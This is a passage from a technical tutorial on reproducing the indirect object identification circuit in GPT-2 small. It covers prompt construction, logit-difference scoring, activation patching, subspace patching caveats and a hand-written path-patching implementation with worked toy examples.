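| Dan, Sid | 5.28 | 1.72 |
| Martin, Amy | 5.77 | 2.60 |

In all four rows, the model scores higher when the answer is the second name, by about 2 on average. These prompts can't show whether GPT-2 small favours the second position or the name "Sid", because Sid always comes second and Dan always comes first. The overall average cancels both effects. To measure them separately, a student needs four prompts per pair, including two that begin "When Sid and Dan".

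### Tokens and positions

GPT-2's tokenizer treats " Mary", with a leading space, and "Mary" as different tokens. After "gave a drink to", the model predicts " Mary", so code that looks up "Mary" reads the wrong logit. If the prompt ends in a space, that space becomes a separate token and " Mary" is no longer the natural continuation.

A name at the start of a text has no leading space, so "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" contains two different tokens for John. A head that matches identical tokens won't match these two. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates put another word before the first name.

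**Each name should be one token.** A two-token name shifts every later token by one position. It also makes the score unreliable, because the logit at END covers only the first piece of the name, which other names may share. Tokenizers differ between models, so a list of names that works for GPT-2 may fail elsewhere. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used each model's tokenizer to check every name in the phrase "I am {name}". In TransformerLens, `to_single_token` raises an error if a name is longer than one token.

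**Equal lengths.** Code usually reads the prediction from the last position of each row in a batch. If the prompts differ in length and are padded on the right, a shorter prompt's row ends in a padding token, and the code scores the model's prediction after that token. The notebook avoids this by using only 15-token prompts. Padding on the left also works, because it puts END last in every row. But it doesn't align S1 and S2, so a student who mixes templates still has to record the position of each role in each template.

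The notebook adds a start-of-text marker to each prompt because GPT-2 treats the first token unusually, and its behaviour is often more stable when that token isn't part of the sentence. Prompts can work with or without the marker if the student is consistent. If the clean prompt has the marker and the corrupted one doesn't, their positions differ by one, so an experiment would replace each token's activations with its neighbour's. In the Mary and John sentence, position 10 is the second "John" with the marker and "gave" without it. Printing one prompt from each template as a numbered list of tokens will reveal most of these mistakes.

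### The logit difference

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at END. The logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{IO}} - z_{\text{S}},$$

where IO and S stand for the two names. The softmax gives each token the log probability

$$\log p_v = z_v - \log\sum_w e^{z_w}.$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for both names and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\log p_{\text{IO}} - \log p_{\text{S}} = z_{\text{IO}} - z_{\text{S}}.$$

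In the milk sentence, for example, the two logits differ by 2.74, which is also the natural logarithm of 70.07% divided by 4.54%.

The logit difference stays the same when both names' logits change by the same amount. For instance, adding a constant to every logit changes neither the logit difference nor the model's predictions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logit of every name. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose Mary over John, so it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit.

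The score compares only the two names, so a high logit difference doesn't mean that "Mary" is the model's top prediction. Suppose a change to the model raised the logit of "the" in the milk sentence from 15.38 to 20. The probability of "the" would rise to about 83% and that of "Mary" would fall to about 12%, but the logit difference would still be 2.74. The logit difference also rises by the same amount whether the logit of "Mary" goes up by one or that of "John" goes down by one. Printing the top few tokens and both names' log probabilities for a sample of prompts is therefore useful.

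Averaging can also hide failures. If nine prompts have a logit difference of 4 and one has −0.5, the mean is 3.55, almost the same as the published figure, although the model prefers the wrong name in one prompt out of ten. Reporting the spread along with the mean helps. Across Wang and colleagues' prompts, the standard deviation was about 40% of the mean, or roughly 1.4, which puts zero about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the values were normally distributed, about 0.6% would be negative, close to the 0.7% the researchers observed.

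Given this spread, a replication using 100 prompts drawn from the same templates and names should usually get an average within 0.3 of the published mean.

### Probability and accuracy

Wang and colleagues report a mean logit difference of 3.56, IO ranked above S in 99.3% of prompts, and a mean IO probability of 49%. A replication should come close to these figures.

The probability of the right name shows how often the model would produce it. This probability is less useful for finding the heads that determine which of the two names the model predicts, because it also changes when a component makes "the" more or less likely.

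Probability also can't fall below zero, which matters when an experiment starts from a corrupted prompt. In one of Zhang and Nanda's set-ups, the original answer had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than three percentage points. The negative name mover 11.10 stood out from the other heads when measured by logit difference, but not by probability.

Accuracy changes only when an intervention changes which token has the highest logit. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the odds in favour of the right name drop from 55:1 to less than 3:1, but accuracy stays the same.

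Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a prompt as correct if the right name's logit was higher than the other name's. Six models of GPT-2 small's size, including GPT-2 small, scored between 98.9% and 99.8%. Mueller and colleagues applied two rules to the same prompts. GPT-2 small scored 99% when it only had to choose between the two names, and 92% when the right name had to be its top prediction.

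This explains much of the 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, where the first word the model generated had to be the right name. Most of the rest of the gap comes from one object, "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave the keys, but on only 19 of the other 255.

| Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | IO scores above S | 99.3% |
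| Mueller and colleagues | IO scores above S | 99% |
| Mueller and colleagues | IO is the top token | 92% |
| *Reading Task Failure*, without "the keys" | First generated word is IO | 92.5% |
| *Reading Task Failure*, all prompts | First generated word is IO | 79.7% |

All five figures can therefore describe the same model. One possible explanation for the "keys" prompts is that the model continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, the right name could still score above the wrong one. A student can check this by comparing the two names' logits on those prompts.

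The effect of "the keys" appeared in all five random sets of 300 prompts. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on the "keys" prompts was at least 75% in every set. A student should break results down by object and template before treating the prompts as interchangeable.

### What each corrupted prompt removes

Patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, so it can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore decides which part of the computation an experiment can find. These corruptions all start from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

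| Corruption | Names in the new prompt | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name | Mary, John, Mary | The opening clause, and the fact that a name repeats | Which name repeats, and the answer |
| Three unrelated names (ABC) | Alice, Bob, Carol | The grammar, and the positions that hold names | All the names, and no name repeats |
| Swap the name order | John, Mary, John | Both names, which one repeats, and the answer | The positions of IO and S1 |
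| Random names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Bob | The positions of IO, S1 and S2 | The identities of the names |
| Gaussian noise on S2 | Mary, John, a noisy vector | Every other token | The identity of S2 |

**Swapping the repeated name** changes a single token and produces another valid IOI prompt. The student must score both prompts with the same two tokens in the same order. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) takes the indirect object and subject from the clean prompt and uses them for both. With the notebook's John and Mary pair, "Mary" minus "John" is 3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one. If the code picks the indirect object separately for each prompt, the values are 3.34 and 3.20, and patching has almost no difference to restore.

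This corruption can reveal how the model keeps track of which name was repeated, but not how it detects that a name has occurred twice, because both prompts repeat a name. The results are also easy to misread, because an intervention that destroys all information about both names would bring the logit difference to about zero, halfway between the two runs, without restoring the right answer.

**The ABC set** removes both the original names and the repetition. Wang and colleagues used it for path patching and ablation. The corrupted sentence has no single right answer, but the student can still compare the logits of "Mary" and "John". Mueller and colleagues use "ABC" for a corruption that replaces only the third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". This removes the repetition but leaves both candidate answers in the sentence, so results from the two versions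 aren't directly comparable.

**Swapping the name order** leaves the right answer unchanged, so the model should do about as well on the new prompt. The swap is useful when a student patches activations from the new prompt into the original, because those activations carry the wrong information about where John first appeared. The random-name version instead keeps the positions and changes the identities. Wang and colleagues used both to separate the two kinds of information that S-inhibition heads carry. Whichever order the original prompt uses, patching "at IO" is ambiguous unless the student specifies whether it means the same position in both prompts or the same role.

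**Gaussian noise** doesn't need a matching replacement token. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of S2, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, the average probability of the right name fell from 48.1% to 12.9%. But the noisy vector isn't the embedding of any real token, and nothing like it appeared in the model's training.

The name mover heads behaved differently as a result. On clean prompts, they gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Swapping the repeated name instead preserved the usual pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement token exists. Their evidence that noise disrupts the normal mechanism is tentative, but suitable names are easy to find for IOI,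 so there is little reason to risk using noise.

### The average that kept the answer's main clue

In early versions of their work, Wang and colleagues mistakenly computed the means for mean ablation by averaging each head's output over IOI prompts from the same template. Ablating the duplicate token heads and induction heads this way had little effect, so the model seemed to hardly need them.

A simplified formula shows why. Suppose that a head's output is

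$$h = g + r\,d + n,$$

where $g$ depends only on the template, $n$ depends on the particular names, and $d$ is a vector that signals a repeated name. The number $r$ is 1 if a name repeats and 0 if not. Every IOI prompt has $r = 1$, so the average over IOI prompts is

$$\bar h_{\text{IOI}} = g + d + \bar n.$$

Replacing the head's output with this average obscures the names but leaves the signal $d$ intact, so later heads still receive the information that some name has occurred twice.

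Averaging ABBA and BABA prompts separately would also preserve the position of S1, because S1 is the second name in every ABBA prompt. That position is most of the information these heads pass on.

In the ABC set, no name repeats, so $r = 0$ and the average becomes

$$\bar h_{\text{ABC}} = g + \bar n'.$$

The signal is gone, and ablating the heads now shows how much the model depends on it. Real heads may not add up their information so neatly, but an average over any set of prompts still tends to keep what the prompts have in common.

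Wang and colleagues took the average separately for each template to keep the grammar intact. Position 10 is the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", but it is "school" in "Then, Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give". An average over both templates would mix a name with a place, and some of the damage from the ablation would be unrelated to IOI.

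Even the correct average keeps some useful information, including that a head is writing a name. Ablation with the ABC set therefore tests how the model predicts one name over another, but not how it predicts a name instead of another kind of word.

The ABC set can also reintroduce the original mistake in a few prompts. If the code draws three names from a list of 100 without excluding the ones already used, about 3% of the prompts will contain a repeated name. Drawing the names without replacement prevents this, and a one-line check can confirm that all three names differ.

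## Locating the computation with logit attribution and activation patching

Once the prompts and the score are ready, a student can look for the heads that produce the answer. TransformerLens' exploratory notebook does this on its eight prompts, which have an average logit difference of 3.55. It starts at the output and works backwards because an analyst already knows how to interpret the output.

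### Direct logit attribution

Let $x$ be the final residual vector at END with its mean subtracted, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Let $u_{\text{IO}}$ and $u_{\text{S}}$ be the unembedding vectors for the two names, already multiplied by the final layer norm's learned weights. The logit difference is then a dot product plus a constant that comes from the layer norm's bias:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{(u_{\text{IO}}-u_{\text{S}})\cdot x}{\sigma} + (b_{\text{IO}}-b_{\text{S}}).$$

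Since $x$ is the sum of the embeddings and every component's output $c$, the dot product splits into one term per component,

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{(u_{\text{IO}}-u_{\text{S}})\cdot c}{\sigma},$$

which is the component's direct logit attribution. Every component in a prompt must use the same $\sigma$, the one for the full stream. In the notebook's prompts it lies between 16.4 and 19.6. If a student normalises each component separately, the terms no longer add up to the logit difference.

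The terms in the notebook sum to 3.552, which matches the logit difference computed directly. The sum can omit the constant, which cancels across the notebook's balanced prompts.

The logit lens adds up the terms layer by layer to show where the score appears. The running total stays near zero until layer 7. Attention layer 9 then supplies nearly all of the score, and attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it. No MLP contributes much, which is evidence against the idea that an MLP at END deletes the repeated name.

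Most of layer 9's contribution to the score comes from heads 9.9 and 9.6, with 9.9 alone contributing 2.99. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative terms, about −1.9 for 10.7, so the positive terms add up to more than the total score of 3.55. Calling 2.99 "84% of the score" would therefore be misleading. Removing 9.9 lowers the score by less than 2.99 because other heads partly compensate.

A component with no direct attribution may still be essential. Logit attribution measures only what a component writes at the END position along the direction that separates the two names. A head that detects the repetition at S2 writes to a different position, so its term is zero no matter how much later heads depend on it.

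### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching can find such heads. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value and let the rest of the model continue from there.

The score is the fraction of the gap that the replacement closes:

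$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. Negative values mean the patch made performance worse, and values above 1 mean the patched model did better than on the clean prompt.

The notebook corrupts each prompt by swapping which name repeats, so its corrupted prompts are the same eight sentences in a different order. Scored with the clean answers, they must average exactly −3.55, and any other value points to a bug. The formula becomes

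$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}+3.55}{7.10}.$$

A patched logit difference of 0 therefore counts as 50% recovery, although the model has no preference between the names. These made-up probabilities show two ways to get there:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 2% | 3.56 | 100% |
| Corrupted | 2% | 70% | −3.56 | 0% |
| Patched, names tied | 36% | 36% | 0 | 50% |
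| Patched, output destroyed | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of setting all the logits to zero, which recovers half the score.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends also checking each name's log probability. "Mary" becomes more likely in the third row and less likely in the fourth. Another check is to corrupt the prompt by replacing only S2 with a third name. Neither candidate name then appears twice, so the corrupted score should average near zero, and a patch that only destroys information no longer counts as an improvement.

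### Following the residual stream

Each run in the first sweep replaces the whole residual stream at one position at the start of one layer. Covering 12 layers and 15 positions takes 180 runs, each on all eight prompts. In the early layers, only a patch at S2 restores the answer. The effect moves to END over layers 7 and 8, and from then on only a patch at END restores the answer. A patch at the right position recovers nearly the whole score.

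The setup guarantees some of these results. The two prompts are identical before S2, so patching any earlier position must have exactly zero effect, and patching S2 at the start of layer 0 restores the clean sentence. After the last layer, only END can affect the prediction. The sweep's new findings are that the information moves from S2 to END within about two layers and doesn't stop at "gave", "the" or "bag".

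The long column of bright cells at S2 is one signal that remains in the residual stream from layer to layer, so adding up the cells would count it repeatedly and give several hundred per cent. To find where a component writes something new, a student has to patch component outputs instead. Even then the effects overlap, because a clean activation from layer 9 comes from a run in which layers 0 to 8 were also clean. Patching attention layer 9 can therefore restore a signal already credited to layers 7 and 8.

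The row labels are also easy to misread. A patch at the start of layer 8 includes everything that layers 0 to 7 wrote, but nothing from layer 8.

Nanda warns that this sweep tracks where the information is, not what the model does with it. The plot would look the same whether the heads in layers 7 and 8 carry a signal that the name is a repeat, or carry only the name "John" and later heads detect that it had occurred before.

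### Layer outputs and MLP 0

The next two sweeps patch the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Early attention layers matter at S2, and layers 7, 8 and 9 matter at END. Other positions hardly matter. Patching layers 10 and 11 doesn't help, which agrees with their negative direct attribution.

Patching the MLPs has little effect, except for MLP 0 at S2, where the effect is large. Nanda doubts that this is related to IOI, since ablating MLP 0 damages GPT-2 small on most tasks. His best guess is that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, even though these operations aren't inverses, so later layers may mostly read a token's identity from MLP 0's output. S2 is the only position where the two prompts have different tokens, so if he is right, patching MLP 0 there is close to replacing the name in the prompt with the other one.

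Nanda calls his evidence suggestive. A student can test the idea on sentence pairs without names that differ in one word. If MLP 0 also has a large effect at the differing word in these pairs, the effect isn't specific to this circuit.

### Heads, patterns and values

Patching each of the 144 heads at all positions at once picks out three heads in layers 3 to 6, several in layers 7 and 8, and the late heads already found by direct logit attribution. The notebook then patches each head's value vectors and attention pattern separately, leaving the other corrupted each time.

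If $A$ and $v$ are the corrupted pattern and values, and $A'$ and $v'$ the clean ones, the change in the head's output before $W_O$ is

$$A'v' - Av = (A'-A)\,v + A\,(v'-v) + (A'-A)(v'-v).$$

The first term corresponds to patching the pattern and the second to patching the values. The third is small when only the pattern or only the values change much, which is why the two separate effects in the notebook add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole output.

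The heads fall into three groups:

| Group | Heads | Output matters at | What has to change | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | Pattern | The first copy of the name (3.0) or the word after it (5.5, 6.9) |
| Middle | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Values | S2 |
| Late | 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | END | Pattern | IO |

(Where the notebook's comparison with the published circuit lists "L5H0" as an induction head, it means 5.5.)

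The choice of corrupted prompt explains much of this sorting. The middle heads attend from END to S2 in both runs, but S2 holds different information in each, so their values change. The late heads attend to one of the names in the opening clause, which is the same in both runs, so the values there are identical and only the choice of name can change. The early heads also attend to the opening clause, so the same holds for them. If a student replaced all the names with new ones, the late heads' values would change too, and the table would look different.

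The notebook's hypothesis, based on these results, is that early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads move that information to END, and late heads use it to choose which name to attend to. Patching heads one at a time doesn't show which head feeds which, so the links between heads are still a guess.

The six sweeps take 972 patched runs. This is quick on GPT-2 small but soon becomes expensive on larger models or single neurons. Attribution patching estimates every patch at once from the gradient of the score on the corrupted run:

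$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx (a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}.$$

Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching using two forward passes and one backward pass. On IOI, Nanda found it accurate for head outputs, attention patterns and values, but poor for the residual stream and MLP 0, where a patch makes too large a change for a linear estimate to work well.

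### Denoising and noising

The notebook puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. This tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace.

The two can disagree. Suppose the right answer depends on two components, A and B, which carry the needed signal in the clean run but not in the corrupted one. The model may need both (AND) or only one (OR):

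| Run | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | Wrong: A missed | Right: A found |
| Clean | Right | Right |
| Clean, with A noised | Wrong: A found | Right: A missed |

Backup heads behave like an OR, so noising one name mover can make it look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising only the head doesn't restore the answer if "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising only the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects both words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings all matter.

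However, the two directions give identical averages on the notebook's prompts. Each sentence is the clean prompt in one comparison and the corrupted prompt in another, so noising repeats the same eight patched runs with the sign of the score reversed. To see the difference, a student needs a corrupted prompt that lacks the signal, such as the one with a third name.

### Patching part of an activation

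All the sweeps so far replace whole activations. Researchers often want to go further and find a single direction that carries one fact, such as which of the two names came first. For a unit vector $v$, they change only the part of the activation along it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \left(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h\right)v.$$

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch produces the desired output.

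*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use. In the paper's toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output is always $x$ and comes entirely from the third. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two values, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, which makes it look as if the patch found where the network stores its input.

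They then looked for the same effect in IOI, in the hidden layer of MLP 8 at END. This MLP comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions can't affect the output, because $W_{\text{out}}$ projects down to 768. They patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. The score is the percentage fall in the logit difference. A score of 100% means the model has no preference on average, so the scores are about twice what the recovery formula would give.

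| What they patched at END | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8's hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction learned in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

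In the MLP, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards, and in the residual stream it is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three main name movers. Removing this part eliminates most of the effect of the MLP 8 direction but almost none of the effect of the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in MLP 8 with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A random layer can't have learned to store name order, so a successful patch isn't evidence that a layer stores it.

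They consider the residual stream safer because every earlier component at that position writes into it, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, and also chooses subspaces by how independent they are of one another rather than by their effect when patched.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested the toy network's third hidden value, which does carry the input, by removing the disconnected part. Only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the correct answer failed the test.

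After that calculation, the remaining part is shorter than unit length. Rescaling it restores the full effect, but the same is true for the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

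Wu and colleagues' other main objection is to the size of the effect. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean a probability moving from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the logit difference is a lot for one component in a circuit where many contribute. The two groups hardly differ on the facts about IOI. In their own run, Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% by intervening on the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about name order.

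Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small that are inactive on ordinary test prompts. When they trained DAS with the more easily detected kinds of pathway present, 90% to 95% of its successful patches on a pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways, compared with at most 7% on subject–verb agreement. In unmodified GPT-2 small on IOI, only 0.3% of successful DAS patches depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and no whole-activation patches did. This is only partly reassuring, because the check missed nearly all the planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range.

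A student can guard against the problem by always patching the whole activation at the same place too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In MLP 8, the direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer has an effect of −8%, which implies that the rest contributes about −55%. Even the well-supported direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole stream, by 17 points. In their own experiments, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training DAS to match the whole activation's effect instead of maximizing the effect.

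## Writing path patching by hand

The notebook's sweeps find heads that matter, but they don't show how those heads are connected, because patching a head changes the input to every later component. Head 7.9 could affect the name mover 9.9 directly, or it could affect a head in layer 8 that then affects 9.9. Path patching distinguishes these cases by sending the change to one chosen component without letting it pass through the heads in between.

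Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar ambiguity about the output. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or A may write to the output directly while B reads A's contribution and boosts or partly cancels it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output can, because it has no effect in the first case.

### The four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in their IOI paper. They call the earlier head the sender and the component that reads its output the receiver, which is usually the query, key or value of a later head. To measure the link from a sender to a receiver's query:

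1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output in place, and freeze every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute. Save the query that the receiver would compute.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen. Replace only the receiver's query with the saved one, let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference.

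The third run is only for calculating the receiver's query, so its prediction doesn't matter. In the fourth run the sender has its clean output again, so the saved query is the only change.

This is a noising experiment that uses corrupted prompts from the ABC set. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts and reported the change in logit difference, so a useful link has a negative effect. Barez and colleagues instead subtracted the patched score from the clean one, so the same link has a positive effect.

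The receiver can also be the final residual stream at END, if we want to find which heads affect the logits directly. In that case, no run is needed after the third. With several receivers, the third run can save all their queries at once. The receivers' outputs are frozen too, so a change in head 9.9 can't affect the query saved for head 10.0.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards, first testing every head as a sender to the logits, then using the heads they found as receivers in the next round. Working forwards would be harder because a student wouldn't know which of the many later components to test. The backward search still takes many runs. A receiver in layer 9 has 108 possible senders, and each needs its own third and fourth run, so one sweep takes 216 runs after the two that save activations.

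The code also has to patch the sender at the position of the receiver input being tested. Only attention heads move information between positions, so when the other heads are frozen, the sender's change stays at the position where the sender wrote it. The sender is therefore patched at END when testing a name mover's query at END, and at S2 when testing an S-inhibition head's value at S2.

### Routes through MLPs

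Wang and colleagues count a route such as 8.6 → MLP 8 → 9.9 as direct, because the third run recomputes the MLPs. Freezing the MLPs as well leaves only the residual stream between sender and receiver. The post *How To Do Patching Fast* calls this narrower intervention edge patching.

Edge patching is also simpler to code. With everything in between frozen, the receiver's input changes by exactly as much as the sender's output does. If $x$ is the stream that the receiver reads in the clean run and $h$ is the sender's output, the new query is

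$$\tilde q = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}\left(x + h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

A program can add this difference during a single forward pass, so the experiment takes two runs instead of four. The shortcut doesn't work if the MLPs recompute, because the formula leaves out the resulting changes in their outputs.

Both versions are legitimate, but a student who freezes the MLPs shouldn't expect to match Wang and colleagues' numbers exactly. If the two versions give very different results for the same pair of heads, MLPs carry or alter much of the signal between those heads.

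### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the sender outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A middle head copies the sender's output, and the receiver adds the sender's output to the middle head's.

| Run | Sender | Middle head | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the sender, recompute the middle head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch only the direct path | 0 | 2 | 2 |

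The whole effect of the sender is a drop of 4, and the direct path accounts for 2 of it. The example fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
def run(x, sender=None, middle=None, receiver=None):
    s = x if sender is None else sender
    m = s if middle is None else middle
    r = s + m if receiver is None else receiver
    return s, m, r

s_corr, _, _ = run(0)                              # corrupted
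_, m_clean, _ = run(2)                             # clean
_, _, saved = run(2, sender=s_corr, middle=m_clean)
_, _, result = run(2, receiver=saved)              # 2
_, _, unfrozen = run(2, sender=s_corr)             # 0
```

The last line leaves out `middle=m_clean`, so the middle head recomputes from the corrupted sender and the receiver drops to 0. This is the result of ordinary patching. If the student labels it "direct effect", they can't detect the mistake from the output.

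Adding an MLP shows how the last section's choice between recomputing and freezing MLPs changes the result. If the MLP also copies the sender and the receiver adds all three values, the clean total is 6. Patching the direct path gives 2 if the MLP recomputes and 4 if it stays frozen.

The original example gives 2 even if the student swaps the clean and corrupted inputs, so it doesn't expose that mistake. To fix this, the receiver can add the sender's output to three times the middle head's output. The clean total is then 8, the correct patch gives 6, and the swapped version gives 2.

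### Errors, symptoms and checks

| Error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted swapped | The score before patching is near 0 instead of about 3.5 | Run steps 3 and 4 with nothing patched, which should return the clean score |
| Heads left unfrozen | Early heads seem to have strong direct links to many late ones | Run the toy case through the same code |
| Wrong position | Effects are zero or much too small | Print the token at the patched position in both prompts |
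| Receiver's output patched instead of its query, key or value | All three give the same result | Check that patching the query leaves the receiver's values unchanged |
| Leftover hooks | Results depend on the order in which notebook cells ran | Rerun the clean prompt and compare the score with the first one |
| Layer norm mishandled | Effects have the wrong size, although the ranking may look plausible | Compare with direct logit attribution, as described below |

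Swapped inputs are the best documented of these errors. arena-in-12-weeks' *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a companion to ARENA's exercises, warns that "Most bugs are swapped variables" and tells students to use names such as `clean_cache` and `corrupted_cache` throughout. The layer-norm problem comes up in the comments on *How To Do Patching Fast*. The other rows follow from the algorithm and how hooks work.

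A hook is a function that reads or overwrites an activation during a run. If a program leaves an overwriting hook attached, the next experiment starts with a model that is already patched. In TransformerLens, calling `reset_hooks()` before each experiment prevents this.

Patching the receiver's output instead of its query, key or value is an easy mistake. In GPT-2 small, each of these has 64 numbers at each position, as does the output before $W_O$, so the code raises no error. But the output mixes the effects of all three inputs, so patching it can't show which one the sender changed. A variant of the mistake is to save the receiver's output after the third run has frozen it. The code then saves the clean value, and the measured effect is exactly zero for every sender.

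The code must add the sender's difference to the receiver's input before layer norm, then recompute the layer norm, as in Wang and colleagues' third run. Adding the difference to an input that has already been normalised gives the wrong result.

### Tests with known answers

Several experiments should give exactly zero, apart from rounding:

- The corrupted prompt is the same as the clean one.
- The sender is in the same layer as the receiver, or a later one. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so neither can read the other's output.
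- The code patches the sender at S2 and the receiver's query at END. The frozen heads can't carry the change from one position to the other.

Code that never applies the patch would pass all of these tests, so a student also needs one whose correct answer is not zero. Heads in layer 11 work for this because no attention layer comes after them. Path patching from 11.10 to the logits should therefore exactly match ordinary noising of 11.10 at END.

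Freezing the MLPs and the final layer norm's scaling gives a stricter test. The change in logit difference should then equal the change in the sender's direct logit attribution between the clean and patched runs, if both attributions use the clean run's $\sigma$. If the two changes match, unfreezing the MLPs and the scaling will show how much they contribute.

A test for missing freezes only works if there is an attention layer between the sender and the receiver. There is none between layers 8 and 9, so a student who tests only 8.6 or 8.10 against 9.9 will get the same saved query whether or not the code freezes anything, and won't notice the error. With a sender in layer 7 or earlier, a missing freeze can change the saved query.

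### Where a set of course notes goes wrong

Northeastern University's *Week 8* notes describe path patching in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into a corrupted run. That is a valid denoising experiment, but the notes never mention freezing. The steps are to run the corrupted prompt up to component B, replace A's output with its clean value, let B read the modified residual stream, and continue.

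Whether this works depends on the implementation. A student who waits until the forward pass reaches B and changes only B's input gets correct edge patching, because the heads in between have already run. The obvious implementation is to put a hook on A, but then every head between A and B recomputes, as in the last line of the toy code. If the student instead edits the residual stream itself just before B, the change also reaches all the components after B. The notes would be clearer if they included an instruction to freeze the other heads and patch only B's input.

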